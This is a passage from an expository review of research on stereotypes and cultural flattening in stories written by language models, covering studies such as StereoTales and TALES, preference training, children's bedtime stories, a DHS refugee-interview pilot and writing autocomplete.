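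In Mistral's completions, English-speaking, Nordic and Latin American countries had the fewest markers, while Eastern European and Baltic countries had relatively many, so the pattern does not divide neatly between the West and everywhere else. East Asian cultures had many markers overall but few explanations in parentheses.

Li and colleagues also gave the models prompts that left out the neighbour's nationality. The foods, instruments and other items in these completions overlapped most with those the models gave for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries, so the models tended to describe an unspecified neighbour much as they described a Western one. The models have since been replaced, but their short completions make this tendency easier to see than a whole story would.

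### One plot for many nations

Models can also tell much the same story about every country, even when they fill it with local detail. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and repeated the request for 236 countries and territories. They collected 50 stories for each in January 2025, or 11,800 in total.

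In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small home town, which is losing its people or its sense of history. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In Norwegian stories, a young woman called Freya or Astrid meets a forest spirit who warns her that the village is out of balance with nature, and she usually responds by organising the community. In a story for Ghana, the young people of a village have forgotten its traditions because of their phones, until the heroine arranges a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Some Indian characters leave home for an education, but many return.

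Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories even have the same title, "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the American titles begin with "The Last Train".

Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Norway, argue that the Norwegian stories aren't very Norwegian. Freya is a rare name there, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. The best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot. Askeladden, the "Ash Lad", leaves his family, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom, with no thought of going back. The generated plot is closer to Hallmark's American television films, about 40% of which involve a return to the heroine's home town, according to a newspaper analysis they cite. Rettberg and Wigers describe the model's picture of most countries as an outsider's view, in which fjords are associated more with the film *Frozen* than with ferries or salmon farms.

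The plot softens subjects such as war and protest. In one Palestinian story, soldiers with batons surround a group of young men near some olive trees, and the villagers' protests turn into tree planting and a festival. The Israeli stories mostly keep war in the background, and their villains are individuals or companies, such as a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. Many of their protagonists have an Arab friend or parent and win over hostile neighbours with a festival or a work of art. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the stories are bland partly because violent material was filtered out of the training data and partly because models tend to reproduce common patterns.

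The researchers read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely but only sampled many of the others, so their claim about all 236 countries is less certain than their findings about these four. They also ask whether the prompt caused the similarity. "A Norwegian story" could easily be read as a request for a story about being Norwegian, and heritage is an obvious subject for such a story.

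*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) supports the general finding with a different method and more models and topics. It covers five models, 125 topics and 193 nationalities, and compares the stories after hiding the words associated with particular cultures. Hiding 9% to 17% of the words made stories about different cultures indistinguishable, which indicates that the models apply the same template everywhere. Many of the hidden words were stereotypical, and for 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the hidden words were offensive on average.

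### What readers in India objected to

Unlike these studies, *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) asked people from the country concerned, in this case India, to assess the stories systematically. The researchers first showed English stories by GPT-4 to 24 people at an Indian academic institution, nine in focus groups and 15 individually. The stories were set in the places the participants came from. Participants highlighted anything that seemed wrong or out of place and explained why, and the researchers sorted these comments into seven categories.

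| Category | Example from a story | Participant's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka | Selling meat there would violate religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | All of Pune is abuzz over one wedding | "How rich is the person?" |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a man in South India | Many people there prefer tea |
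| Oversimplification | A meal includes "Kolkata fish curry" | The phrase is too vague, since the city has many distinct fish dishes |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | "Phuphaji" means "aunt" | The word refers to an aunt's husband |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas | A priest with that name would be in a church |

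The researchers then recruited 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages to apply these categories to 540 stories by six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each person read five stories set in their own area, some in English and some in an Indian language they spoke natively. They marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories.

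The categories behind the 88% figure include spelling mistakes and plot holes, so it is not the share of stories that contained stereotypes. Each of the 108 readers read five stories that no other reader saw, and someone else from the same town might have marked different passages. The study also had no stories by human writers for comparison, and a novelist from Delhi writing about a village in Kerala would presumably get some things wrong too.

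Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil contained 56% more problems than stories in English, and those in nine languages with less training text, such as Telugu and Odia, contained about four times as many as the English ones. Most of the increase came from errors in the language itself. But cultural inaccuracies were less common in the nine languages, at 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to the stories having fewer cultural details to get wrong.

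Models can also make fewer errors by saying little about a culture. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story (3.5) and would have ranked first in a test that only counted mistakes, but it also mentioned the fewest culturally specific items, such as dishes, clothes and rituals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly more problems (3.9) but mentioned nearly twice as many of these items and misrepresented a smaller share of them. Its stories were also rated the most relatable, averaging 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for Llama's.

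Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people contained about one more misrepresentation than those set in large cities. The models often seem to have the relevant facts but fail to use them when writing a story, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of the errors. Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions, such as where a particular statue in Manipur stands. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of the questions in English and 60% of those in Indian languages. Accuracy in English was similar when each model was asked only about its own mistakes.

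### Cultural detail and exoticism

The Indian participants wanted cultural detail, and many of their complaints were that the detail was too vague. One objected that a story called the decorative floor art at a Kolkata wedding "rangoli", a term used across India, instead of "alpana", the local word. Another objected that a story called the early-morning music of a Kerala temple Carnatic, the general name for South Indian classical music, instead of Sopanam, the specific name for this music.

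Details often felt exotic because of where they appeared in the story. A participant from Rajasthan accepted angrakhi and lehenga, two kinds of traditional dress, as festival clothes but not as school clothes. A participant also found Kathakali, a dance-drama from Kerala, too specialised for a casual school group. These objections match the test that Ghosh and colleagues applied to images, in which exoticism is a stereotyped feature that stays the same when the activity changes.

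Clichés are harder to judge because they may be accurate. The participant who objected to filter coffee agreed that people in South India drink it. One participant said of several stories, "I would say the writer is not from India", because the stories relied on things that India is known for abroad. The same outsider's view appears in GPT-4.1 Nano's story about a woman called María, who speaks in a "soft Ecuadorian accent" when she asks her partner to wash the dishes. The couple met in Quito and nothing suggests that they live abroad, so an Ecuadorian would hardly notice the accent.

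Whether a cultural detail needs explaining also depends on the intended reader. Explaining that harira is a lentil soup helps someone in Ohio who has never eaten it but would seem odd to someone in Algiers. *Computational Orientalism* (2026), which proposes criteria for detecting Orientalism in generated text, objects to cultural explanation only when it is one-sided. In its example, a model attributes conflicts in the Middle East to "tribal loyalties" but conflicts in the West to "partisan polarization". By this standard, a model that explains harira should also explain an unfamiliar American dish to an Algerian reader.

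People from the same culture won't always agree on which portrayals are inaccurate or offensive. A professional writer in *Fabula* (2026), a project to build an AI writing assistant with writers, stressed that cultural specificity is hard to define or capture. Bhagat and colleagues likewise accept that one participant may see an inaccuracy where another does not. The judgements in *TALES* are therefore better evidence of which kinds of detail bother readers than of whether any one sentence is offensive.

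Having another model make these judgements could save developers money, but its reliability can vary by community. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested model judges on illustrated AI stories for five African communities. It found that details which seem plausible to outsiders can strike members of the community as foreign, generic or incomplete. The model judges agreed closely with Luo representatives, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89, but they scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than Xichangana representatives did, so a developer relying on those scores could have approved stories that the people portrayed did not recognise.

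## What newer models do, and where the patterns come from

Developers have since replaced most of the models described so far. The broadest study of newer models is *StereoTales*, which Giskard published in May 2026 with Stefano Palminteri of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. It covers about 650,000 stories in ten languages, written by 23 models from GPT-4o (2024) to 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

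### Building a character from one attribute

The researchers listed 19 attributes, such as gender, religion, income and housing, with 79 possible values in total. Each prompt specified one value and one of 36 situations, so a model might have to write about a nonbinary person changing a spark plug. The model chose everything else about the character. Native speakers translated the 2,844 prompts, and each model answered every prompt once in each language.

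Three small models from OpenAI and Google then read each story of about 200 words and recorded the character's other attributes. The majority answer became the recorded value, or "unknown" if all three disagreed or the story gave no clear evidence. The researchers checked the results against 30 stories they had labelled by hand. The models' answers contradicted the hand labels about 5% of the time overall, and 13% of the time on immigration status and profession.

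Next came the search for traits that go with a fixed attribute unusually often. The researchers first tested whether two attributes were related at all, for instance whether a character's profession depended on their gender, and dropped the weak relationships. They then tested individual pairs of values, such as "nonbinary" and "arts", with a correction for the large number of comparisons. A pair also needed a *lift* of at least 2:

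lift = share of characters with the trait in the group / share of characters with the trait in all groups together

The following example uses invented counts. One model has written 360 stories about each gender, one for every situation in every language.

| Profession | Nonbinary people | Women | Men | All characters | Highest lift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 180 (50%) | 54 (15%) | 36 (10%) | 25% | 50 / 25 = 2.0 | kept |
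| Healthcare | 54 (15%) | 108 (30%) | 54 (15%) | 20% | 30 / 20 = 1.5 | dropped |

Women in this example are twice as likely as anyone else to work in healthcare, but the association fails because they raise the overall average. With groups of equal size, lift can't exceed 3 for three groups or 2 for two, and it reaches 2 only if the trait never appears in the other group. Real groups are not always equal, so these limits are looser in practice, but the rule still makes stereotypes hard to detect for attributes with only two values, such as immigrant and citizen. On Giskard's list of harmful associations, "immigrant" is the fixed attribute only once, for one model.

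The prompts also ask for a story that reveals "many details about the character's socio-economic background" and suggest 13 kinds of detail, including religion, sexual orientation and immigration status. An ordinary story about a spark plug would mention few of these. The results therefore show which traits a model picks when asked for such details, not how often a typical user would see them. Adding an explicit ban on stereotypes to the prompt lowered the number of associations.

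The study's 19 attributes don't include race, which is the biggest gap for the portrayals described in earlier sections. The closest attribute is geographic origin, which puts a Black American and a white American in the same group. Each association also links only two values, so the study never tests a combination such as Latina women. It therefore can't show whether newer models still call Latinas "vibrant" or Black women "resilient".

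### What the models had in common

The analysis found 1,580 different associations, 784 of them in the data for all languages together. The British panel of 247 people rated each one from 1 to 5 for how far it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The researchers called an association harmful if its median rating was 4 or more, which was true of 118 of the 784. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) of the harmful associations, along with about 200 benign ones.

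The table gives some of the harmful associations from Giskard's online summary of *StereoTales*.

| Character requested | Trait that appeared unusually often | Models (of 23) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary | works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 |
| From Latin America | basic education | 14 | 2.4 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |
| Jewish | works in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 |
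| Woman | administrative or support job | 3 | 2.5 |

The link between nonbinary people and the arts is the most consistent of these. If there were similar numbers of stories about each of the three genders, a lift of 2.9 would mean that hardly any of the men and women had artistic jobs. The objection is that nonbinary characters have a narrower range of jobs, even though there is nothing insulting about a job such as illustrator. Queer characters similarly had a narrower range of things to talk about in the conversations that Ghosal and colleagues collected.

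The links between Jewish characters and money run in both directions and reproduce an old antisemitic stereotype. The lift of 8.8 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. If 1% of all the characters compared were Jewish, a lift of 8.8 would mean that about 9% of those in business, finance and law were Jewish.

The totals of 20 to 45 cover more than stereotypes about minorities. They include links between conservatives and retirement, rural life and retirement, and poor health and disability. A bare majority of raters can meet the threshold for harm, although the researchers describe it as conservative. If four out of seven raters give a 4 and the other three give a 1, the median is 4 but the mean is only about 2.7. The link between rural characters and retirement counts as harmful with a mean of 2.9.

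The results also depend on who rated the associations. The panel was 89.9% white, and about eight people rated each association, so on average fewer than one of them was not white. The raters read a one-sentence summary of each association, not the stories themselves. The researchers used only British raters because people from different cultures might give opposite ratings that cancel out. They accept that these raters could miss stereotypes that matter elsewhere, so they treat their counts as minimums. The counts could also be too high, because the panel may have objected to associations that the people concerned don't mind.

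The number of harmful associations a model produced had no detectable relationship with its size. Models ranked higher on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences produced slightly more of them (a rank correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). Google's models produced 35 to 45 and OpenAI's 22 to 33, but there were too few models per company to test the difference meaningfully.

### Different languages, different targets

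About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Some of the variation comes from where the characters live. When a Hindi story indicated the character's origin, it was South Asia 84% of the time; in Portuguese stories, it was Latin America 80% of the time. In English stories, Latin Americans (37%) slightly outnumbered North Americans (33%).

Before running their tests, the researchers made a more specific prediction. For each language, they listed the origin and religion its speakers tend to treat as the default, and the minorities in the same community. They expected models to produce fewer harmful associations about the default groups in that language than in others, and more about the minorities. Some results fit this well. The median model produced 2.6 more harmful associations about Latin Americans in English than in the comparison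 languages, and 1.7 more about sub-Saharan Africans in French. In Hindi, models produced fewer about Hindus.

Overall, the evidence for the prediction is weaker than the summary of *StereoTales* suggests. Of the 26 tests on minorities that had enough data, seven showed the expected increase, 15 no significant difference and four a decrease. Muslims were listed as a minority for eight languages, and the expected increase wasn't significant in any of them. The targets clearly change with the language, but they don't reliably follow the local majority's prejudices.

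Christians were the main exception. Harmful associations about them were more common in the seven languages where Christianity is the default religion than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Most of the traits, such as poor education and illiteracy, had little to do with faith. In the English stories, 78% of the Christian characters had low incomes and 46% came from Latin America. The researchers concluded that the label "Christian" evoked a stereotype of poor Latin American immigrants. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, but it is plausible, and it shows how an association recorded under one attribute can actually concern another.

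### Why models pass bias tests and still write stereotypes

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social bias. A typical BBQ question describes two people, such as an old man and a young one, and asks which of them is forgetful. If the text doesn't include this information, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. In *StereoTales*, the same model produced more harmful associations than either of the other Anthropic models tested.

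These results are compatible because BBQ presents the model with the stereotype and gives every question a right answer, whereas no profession is wrong for a nonbinary character in a story. As with the inspiring grandmothers described earlier, the stereotype lies in the repetition, so a filter that checks stories individually would miss it. The model can't detect the repetition either, because it normally writes each story without access to those it wrote for other users.

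That can't be the whole explanation, because models also write stereotypes that are obvious in a single sentence. In an experiment by Yachao Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 filled in the blanks in sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons". It tended to put women with nurses and men with surgeons, and then labelled the resulting sentence "wrong". Training a model to judge stereotypes well doesn't guarantee that it will avoid writing them.

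Giskard's researchers found something similar when they asked the 23 models to rate how harmful the associations were. The models' average ratings agreed moderately well with the British panel's (a rank correlation of 0.62), and every model had produced associations that it rated as harmful. Compared with people, the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration, and slightly overestimated it for gender. Income and education are also among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so a developer who relied on a model to check its own stories would get ratings that were too low for some of the most harmful stereotypes.

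Tests with fixed answers are also limited to the stereotypes their designers thought of. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, instead extracted descriptions from stories and looked for those that were unusually common for one group. They used three models and 87 locations, generating more than 29,000 two-character stories per model for each type of prompt. They report associations such as "successful entrepreneur" for Black characters and "struggles to communicate" for Asian ones. The second resembles the perpetual foreigner stereotype in the stories Shieh and colleagues analysed.

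Pan and colleagues also noticed that the characters in their ordinary stories nearly always cooperated and resolved their differences. Worried that these positive plots hid other associations, they added prompts that asked for a mixture of good and bad events, or for conflict and disappointment. These prompts are useful for finding out what a model can produce, but a stereotype that appears only when a prompt rules out a happy ending is weaker evidence of what most readers will see.

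### Stereotypes in the training text

The best way to show that something causes these portrayals is to change it and see whether the portrayals change too, but few studies have done this. The obvious candidate is the text that models learn from, and the evidence for it is mostly correlational.

*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) used word embeddings to measure stereotypes in web text. Word embeddings are like the text embeddings described earlier, except that each one represents a single word, based on the contexts in which it appears. The researchers sorted 100 personality traits into four groups by calculating whether each trait was closer to words for men or for women, and to words for white people or for Black people.

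With embeddings trained on 840 billion words from the web, 59% of the traits were grouped with white men, 30% with white women, 6% with Black men and 5% with Black women. After the group sizes were evened out, the words for white men's traits were about five times as common in English as those for Black women's. This resembles the difference between unmarked and marked groups, in which the default group is described in ordinary words.

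The figures depend heavily on the method. With embeddings trained on Wikipedia using the same algorithm, Black women's share of the traits rose to 23%. BERT, an early language model, associated more traits with white women than with white men. The racial imbalance is more consistent, since white people were assigned at least 64% of the traits in all six versions.

The main analysis scores race and gender separately and then combines the scores. A trait counts as typical of Black women if it leans towards both Black people and women, so the analysis can't find traits associated only with the combination. Charlesworth and colleagues cite an earlier study by Guo and Caliskan that found such traits using names in whole sentences. We can't learn much about Latina or Asian women in this dataset from either approach, because the racial comparison covers only Black and white people.

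GPT-3 provides more direct evidence, at least for gender. The 2020 version that Lucy and Bamman tested had not been trained on human preferences, yet its stories differed by gender in much the same ways as published novels. Gender stereotypes can therefore appear without that later training. This evidence is still only a comparison, since an experiment would have to train two otherwise identical models on different text.

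A quarter of the harmful associations in *StereoTales* appeared in at least half of the models, and the paper suggests that shared training data and similar later training are responsible. That is reasonable, but the overlap could have other causes. Developers sometimes train models on text written by other models, which would spread a stereotype from one to the next. All the stories also came from the same prompts and went through the same three extractors, so a mistake by the extractors could look like agreement between the models.

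Generated personas of Black women are almost entirely complimentary, but in the embeddings, after the same adjustment, only 48% of the traits linked to Black women were positive. Web text therefore doesn't easily explain the flattery, and something after the first stage of training has probably changed the tone.

### What preference training rewards

The likeliest candidate is the later training on human preferences, or preference training for short. In one common version, developers first train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much human raters would like an answer. They then train the language model to score well without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024), which looks for bias against gender minorities at several stages of this process, gives the standard formula for that trade-off. If the training worked perfectly, the result would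 be:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how closely the model keeps to its old behaviour. Suppose a model asked to describe a Black woman writes an insulting stereotype 20% of the time, a flattering stereotype 40% of the time, and a portrait of an individual the other 40%. The raters dislike insults and have no preference between the other two, so the rewards are −3, 0 and 0. With β at 1, the insults fall to about 1%, and the flattering stereotypes and individual portraits each rise to about 49%. If the raters slightly prefer the flattering stereotype to the individual portrait and give it a reward of 1, its share rises to 73%.

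Training that penalises insults but not compliments could therefore produce the pattern that Cheng and colleagues found. The numbers are invented, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is possible. Cheng and colleagues were also conjecturing when they suggested that words such as "independent" came from attempts to reduce bias.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested leading reward models on pairs of texts, one following a stereotype and the other going against it. The models preferred the text that went against the stereotype for race and religion, but the one that followed it for gender and profession. The average across all categories was close to zero, which hid both tendencies. The preference on race fits the suspicion that training encourages writers' clichés about powerful Black characters, though a text can go against a stereotype without flattering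 anyone. The reward models' preferences also don't establish how a language model trained on them would write.

Comparing a model before and after preference training comes closer to an experiment. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) did this for four OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, on 19 tasks that the researchers chose because they showed bias. On every task, harmful gender stereotypes were less common after reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the rewards. The researchers add that other measures taken at the same stage may have contributed. Another language model rated the responses, so if it had the usual tendency to overlook stereotypes phrased as compliments, it would have missed the kind at issue here. The comparison covers only gender.

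*Aligning to What?* (2025) found much less change. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on human preferences and measured covert biases, which are associations that don't show up as openly prejudiced statements. Most of Mistral's associations did not change significantly, and Llama 3's changed only a little more. The researchers also tried longer training and two other sets of preference data. Because they did the training themselves, the study is an experiment, and it suggests that ordinary preference data does little to remove such associations.

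The two findings are compatible. Preference training may teach a model to avoid statements that a rater would recognise as stereotypes while leaving the associations behind them mostly intact. A proper test of this explanation would count flattering stereotypes in portraits of minorities before and after preference training, which neither study did.

### Narrower choices after training

Preference training might also make portrayals more stereotypical by making them less varied. If raters tend to prefer familiar answers, training makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, which turns small differences in how it portrays groups into large ones.

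Suppose a model initially makes 30% of its nonbinary characters artists, 20% teachers, 20% nurses, 15% engineers and 15% plumbers. For men, the figures are 10% artists, 20% teachers, 10% nurses, 30% engineers and 30% plumbers. One simple way to represent narrowing is to cube each probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The share of artists then rises to 54% among the nonbinary characters and falls to under 2% among the men. This makes nonbinary characters about 35 times as likely as men to be artists, up from three times.

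This explanation of how models portray minorities is a conjecture. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models' answers vary less than people's, which is compatible with it, but they did not compare a model with its own earlier version. *StereoTales* offers a hint that later choices by developers affect who appears in stories. When the prompt left gender open, about 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. The two models come from the same company and probably learned from similar text, so the difference may have arisen afterwards. It could also come from their difference in size.

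### Extra work for unusual pairings

Stereotypes may also affect how a model reaches an answer, even if the answer itself is acceptable. Lee and Lai (2025) tested this in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, using models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. People are usually faster when the categories that share a key match a common association, such as men with careers and women with family. Lee and Lai gave the model a rule such as "men go with career and women with family", or the reverse, and asked it to sort a single name. They then counted the tokens it wrote before answering.

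OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also wrote more in most of the ten tests. In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote more when the rule matched the usual association. With men's and women's names, it wrote about 67 more tokens when the rule paired men with careers than when it paired them with family.

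The models also differed in when they refused, though nearly all refusals came in the tests on race. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while about 84% of Claude's came when the rule followed it. Lee and Lai think differences in safety training are responsible, but this is conjecture because they did not vary the training. Claude often identified the test and discussed its connection with bias, but this didn't explain the pattern in its token counts.

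The main result is experimental, because the researchers changed only the rule and the amount of reasoning changed with it. It is less clear what the result shows about prejudice. All five models also used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than to pair flowers with them, so the test picks up any familiar association, harmful or not. A model may also use more tokens just because an odd instruction takes longer to check.

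Extra reasoning may even reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a related test but measured the models' answers instead of their token counts. Switching on step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied between models and between kinds of bias. This experiment suggests that a model can override an association if it works through the task first. But sorting names is very different from writing fiction, and a model may use the extra reasoning to plan the plot while still relying on a stereotype, such as making the nonbinary character an artist.

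## Where the text is used and what it does to readers

Researchers requested nearly all the texts described so far, and few other people read them. But similar models also write bedtime stories, classroom material, practice interviews for immigration officers and the suggestions that appear as people type. If the portrayals harm readers, it should show up in uses like these.

### Stories for children

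Google's Gemini Storybook writes and illustrates ten-page stories on request. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) cites it to show why parents and teachers might care about *Neutrality Bites*, the study of animal stories mentioned earlier. The researchers gave six models an unfinished line, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and asked for up to three sentences. They used seven animals, four settings and up to three temperatures, and ran each combination 50 times. Software then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

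About 1,300 readers of The Pudding, a data-journalism site, had completed nearly the same line in an earlier survey. They saw only the river version, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows of the table.

| Stories | Female | Male | No gender given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all four settings | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

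The paper reports that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal, but this compares all the models' stories with people's river stories. When only river stories are compared, the figure is a little under five. The models also made fewer of the river animals male than people did. The bias towards males is clearer among the animals that had a gender, of which about 92% were male in the models' stories and 75% in people's.

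People made cats female more often than any other animal, yet the models gave cats no gender in 89% of the river stories, while people did so in 53%. The evidence is mixed on whether developers adopted gender-neutral wording to avoid bias. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while the older GPT-4o made 40% male, so if OpenAI did rely on neutral wording, it does so less in the newer model. Calling a bird "it" is also ordinary English, and people gave no gender to 64% of their birds.

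The prompt never mentions children, and three sentences can easily be written without a pronoun. A ten-page story about a rabbit would probably need one, and this study doesn't show which pronoun a model would use.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt closer to what a parent might type. It asked for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words and varied only who was telling it, which country the family came from, and whether the child was a son or a daughter. Sixteen models produced 62,873 usable stories. The researchers counted words from published dictionaries, including words for *agency* (acting and achieving) and *communion* (caring and belonging).

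Stories for sons contained more agency words than stories for daughters (34.9 against 32.1 per 1,000) and fewer communion words (46.0 against 49.3). With all the models pooled, both differences had the same direction for each of the 12 storytellers and each of the 35 countries.

The differences are consistent but small. In a 150-word story, they come to less than half an agency word and about half a communion word. A son who heard one such story every night for a year would hear roughly 1,910 agency words, and a daughter would hear roughly 1,760. The gap is larger in some models. The ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons overall, but about 50% higher in the stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

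It is also unclear how much of this a listener would notice. Three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories, and their judgements of warmth followed the communion counts fairly well (rank correlation 0.67), but their judgements of agency hardly followed the agency counts (0.25, not reliably different from zero). Muthukumarana and colleagues say their results do not establish that the stories harm children psychologically or that models stereotype more than human storytellers do.

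### Stories about school

Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, looked more closely at Shieh and colleagues' 150,000 classroom stories, in which characters called Maria are usually the struggling students. They divided the 15 school subjects into five in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) and ten in the humanities and social sciences.

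STEM subjects account for 30% of Maria's stories, close to the 33% expected if her stories were spread evenly across the 15 subjects, five of which are STEM. The researchers nonetheless interpret her share as limited representation. STEM subjects account for 46 of Priya's 68 stories, twice the expected share, although most of the 68 come from a single model, PaLM 2.

Vassel and colleagues chose the most harmful stories they could find as illustrations. In one, Ben, a Native American student from Chicago, "defied stereotypes" by winning an economics competition. In another, Carlos, an immigrant, tearfully thanks Sarah for tutoring him. These examples show the range of what the models wrote, but not what a typical student would read.

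Despite the paper's title, no students or other readers took part. The impacts it describes are predictions based on earlier psychology research. A teacher might also reject the story or change the names before the class sees it. Feedback on essays is more direct, because the student whose race the prompt mentions is also the reader. Tan and colleagues found identity language in such feedback, but they analysed the comments, not students' reactions.

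### Practice interviews with simulated refugees

In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested a model that played refugees so that new immigration officers could practise interviewing them. Experienced officers had previously left their normal work to play this part. According to Washington Technology's *DHS generative AI pilot embraces hiccups of emerging tech* (2024), trainees typed questions and the model answered as an applicant, in an exercise meant to resemble a real interview of about three hours.

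Michael Boyce, who led the Department of Homeland Security's AI experts, said he wanted the model to talk about murder and persecution, as real applicants do. He also wanted some inaccuracy, because interpreters and confusion often make real accounts inconsistent. Dastin reports in *US explores AI to train immigration officers on talking to refugees* that Alejandro Mayorkas, then the department's secretary, said trauma makes refugees "reticent", and that the department tried to teach the model to be reticent too.

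These are sensible aims for a rehearsal, but they require someone to decide what a typical refugee sounds like. Stories written by other models give foreigners from some countries a very narrow range of roles. If the simulated applicants were similarly uniform, a trainee might come to expect one kind of story and find a real applicant less believable for telling a different one. This harm is conjectural. Officers who play refugees from memory may also rely on stereotypes, so a fair test would compare the model's simulated applicants with theirs.

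DHS had finished testing by October 2024. Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024) says officers gave positive feedback, especially on the tool's usability and accessibility, and that the department was considering other training uses. In January 2025 DHS (2025) announced a guide for other public bodies that included the pilot as a case study. A copy of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) from the same month still lists the officer-training tool under "Initiation", the first stage of development.

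The tool's current status is unclear. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) does not name it among the tools the department had retired or deleted by July 2026, but that doesn't establish that officers are using it. None of these accounts reports that the model's portrayals harmed a trainee or an applicant, or describes a test for it. Asking trainees whether a tool is easy to use would not detect such harm.

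### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can affect how people portray themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote at least 50 words on a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and an email asking a manager for two weeks off. A randomly chosen group saw GPT-4o's suggestions of up to ten words in grey as they typed. The others wrote without help.

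The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Writers could ignore the suggestions, and the Indian participants accepted about a quarter of them on average. Even so, text from the model made up about 53% of their essays, compared with 42% of the Americans' essays.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
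| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, using only the emails | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indian writers who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indian writers who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indian writers who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

The similarity score is the cosine similarity of the essays' embeddings. The emails contain few obvious cultural references, so they give the best indication that the suggestions changed style as well as subject matter. When people wrote with suggestions, the program was hardly better at guessing their country than if it had always answered "India", which would have been right for 36 of the 65 writers (55%). The changes in what people chose to write about are much less certain, since they would disappear if a few answers had been different.

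The claim that Indians moved towards Americans, and not the reverse, depends on a further comparison, in which only one group had suggestions. Compared with when neither group had them, the two groups' essays were more similar by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions, and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. Both effects are small. The Indian essays also contained more of the model's text, which could explain some of the difference. The results are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 people.

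Some of the changes resemble the exoticising descriptions in generated stories. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Essays on biryani written without suggestions mentioned regional styles and side dishes, while those written with them praised its rich flavours and spices. Agarwal and colleagues say the participants ended up describing their own food and festivals from a Western point of view.

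The suggestions also saved time, cutting the average time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. But each accepted suggestion sped up Indians' writing less than Americans', and Indians edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (63.5%, compared with 59.4% for Americans).

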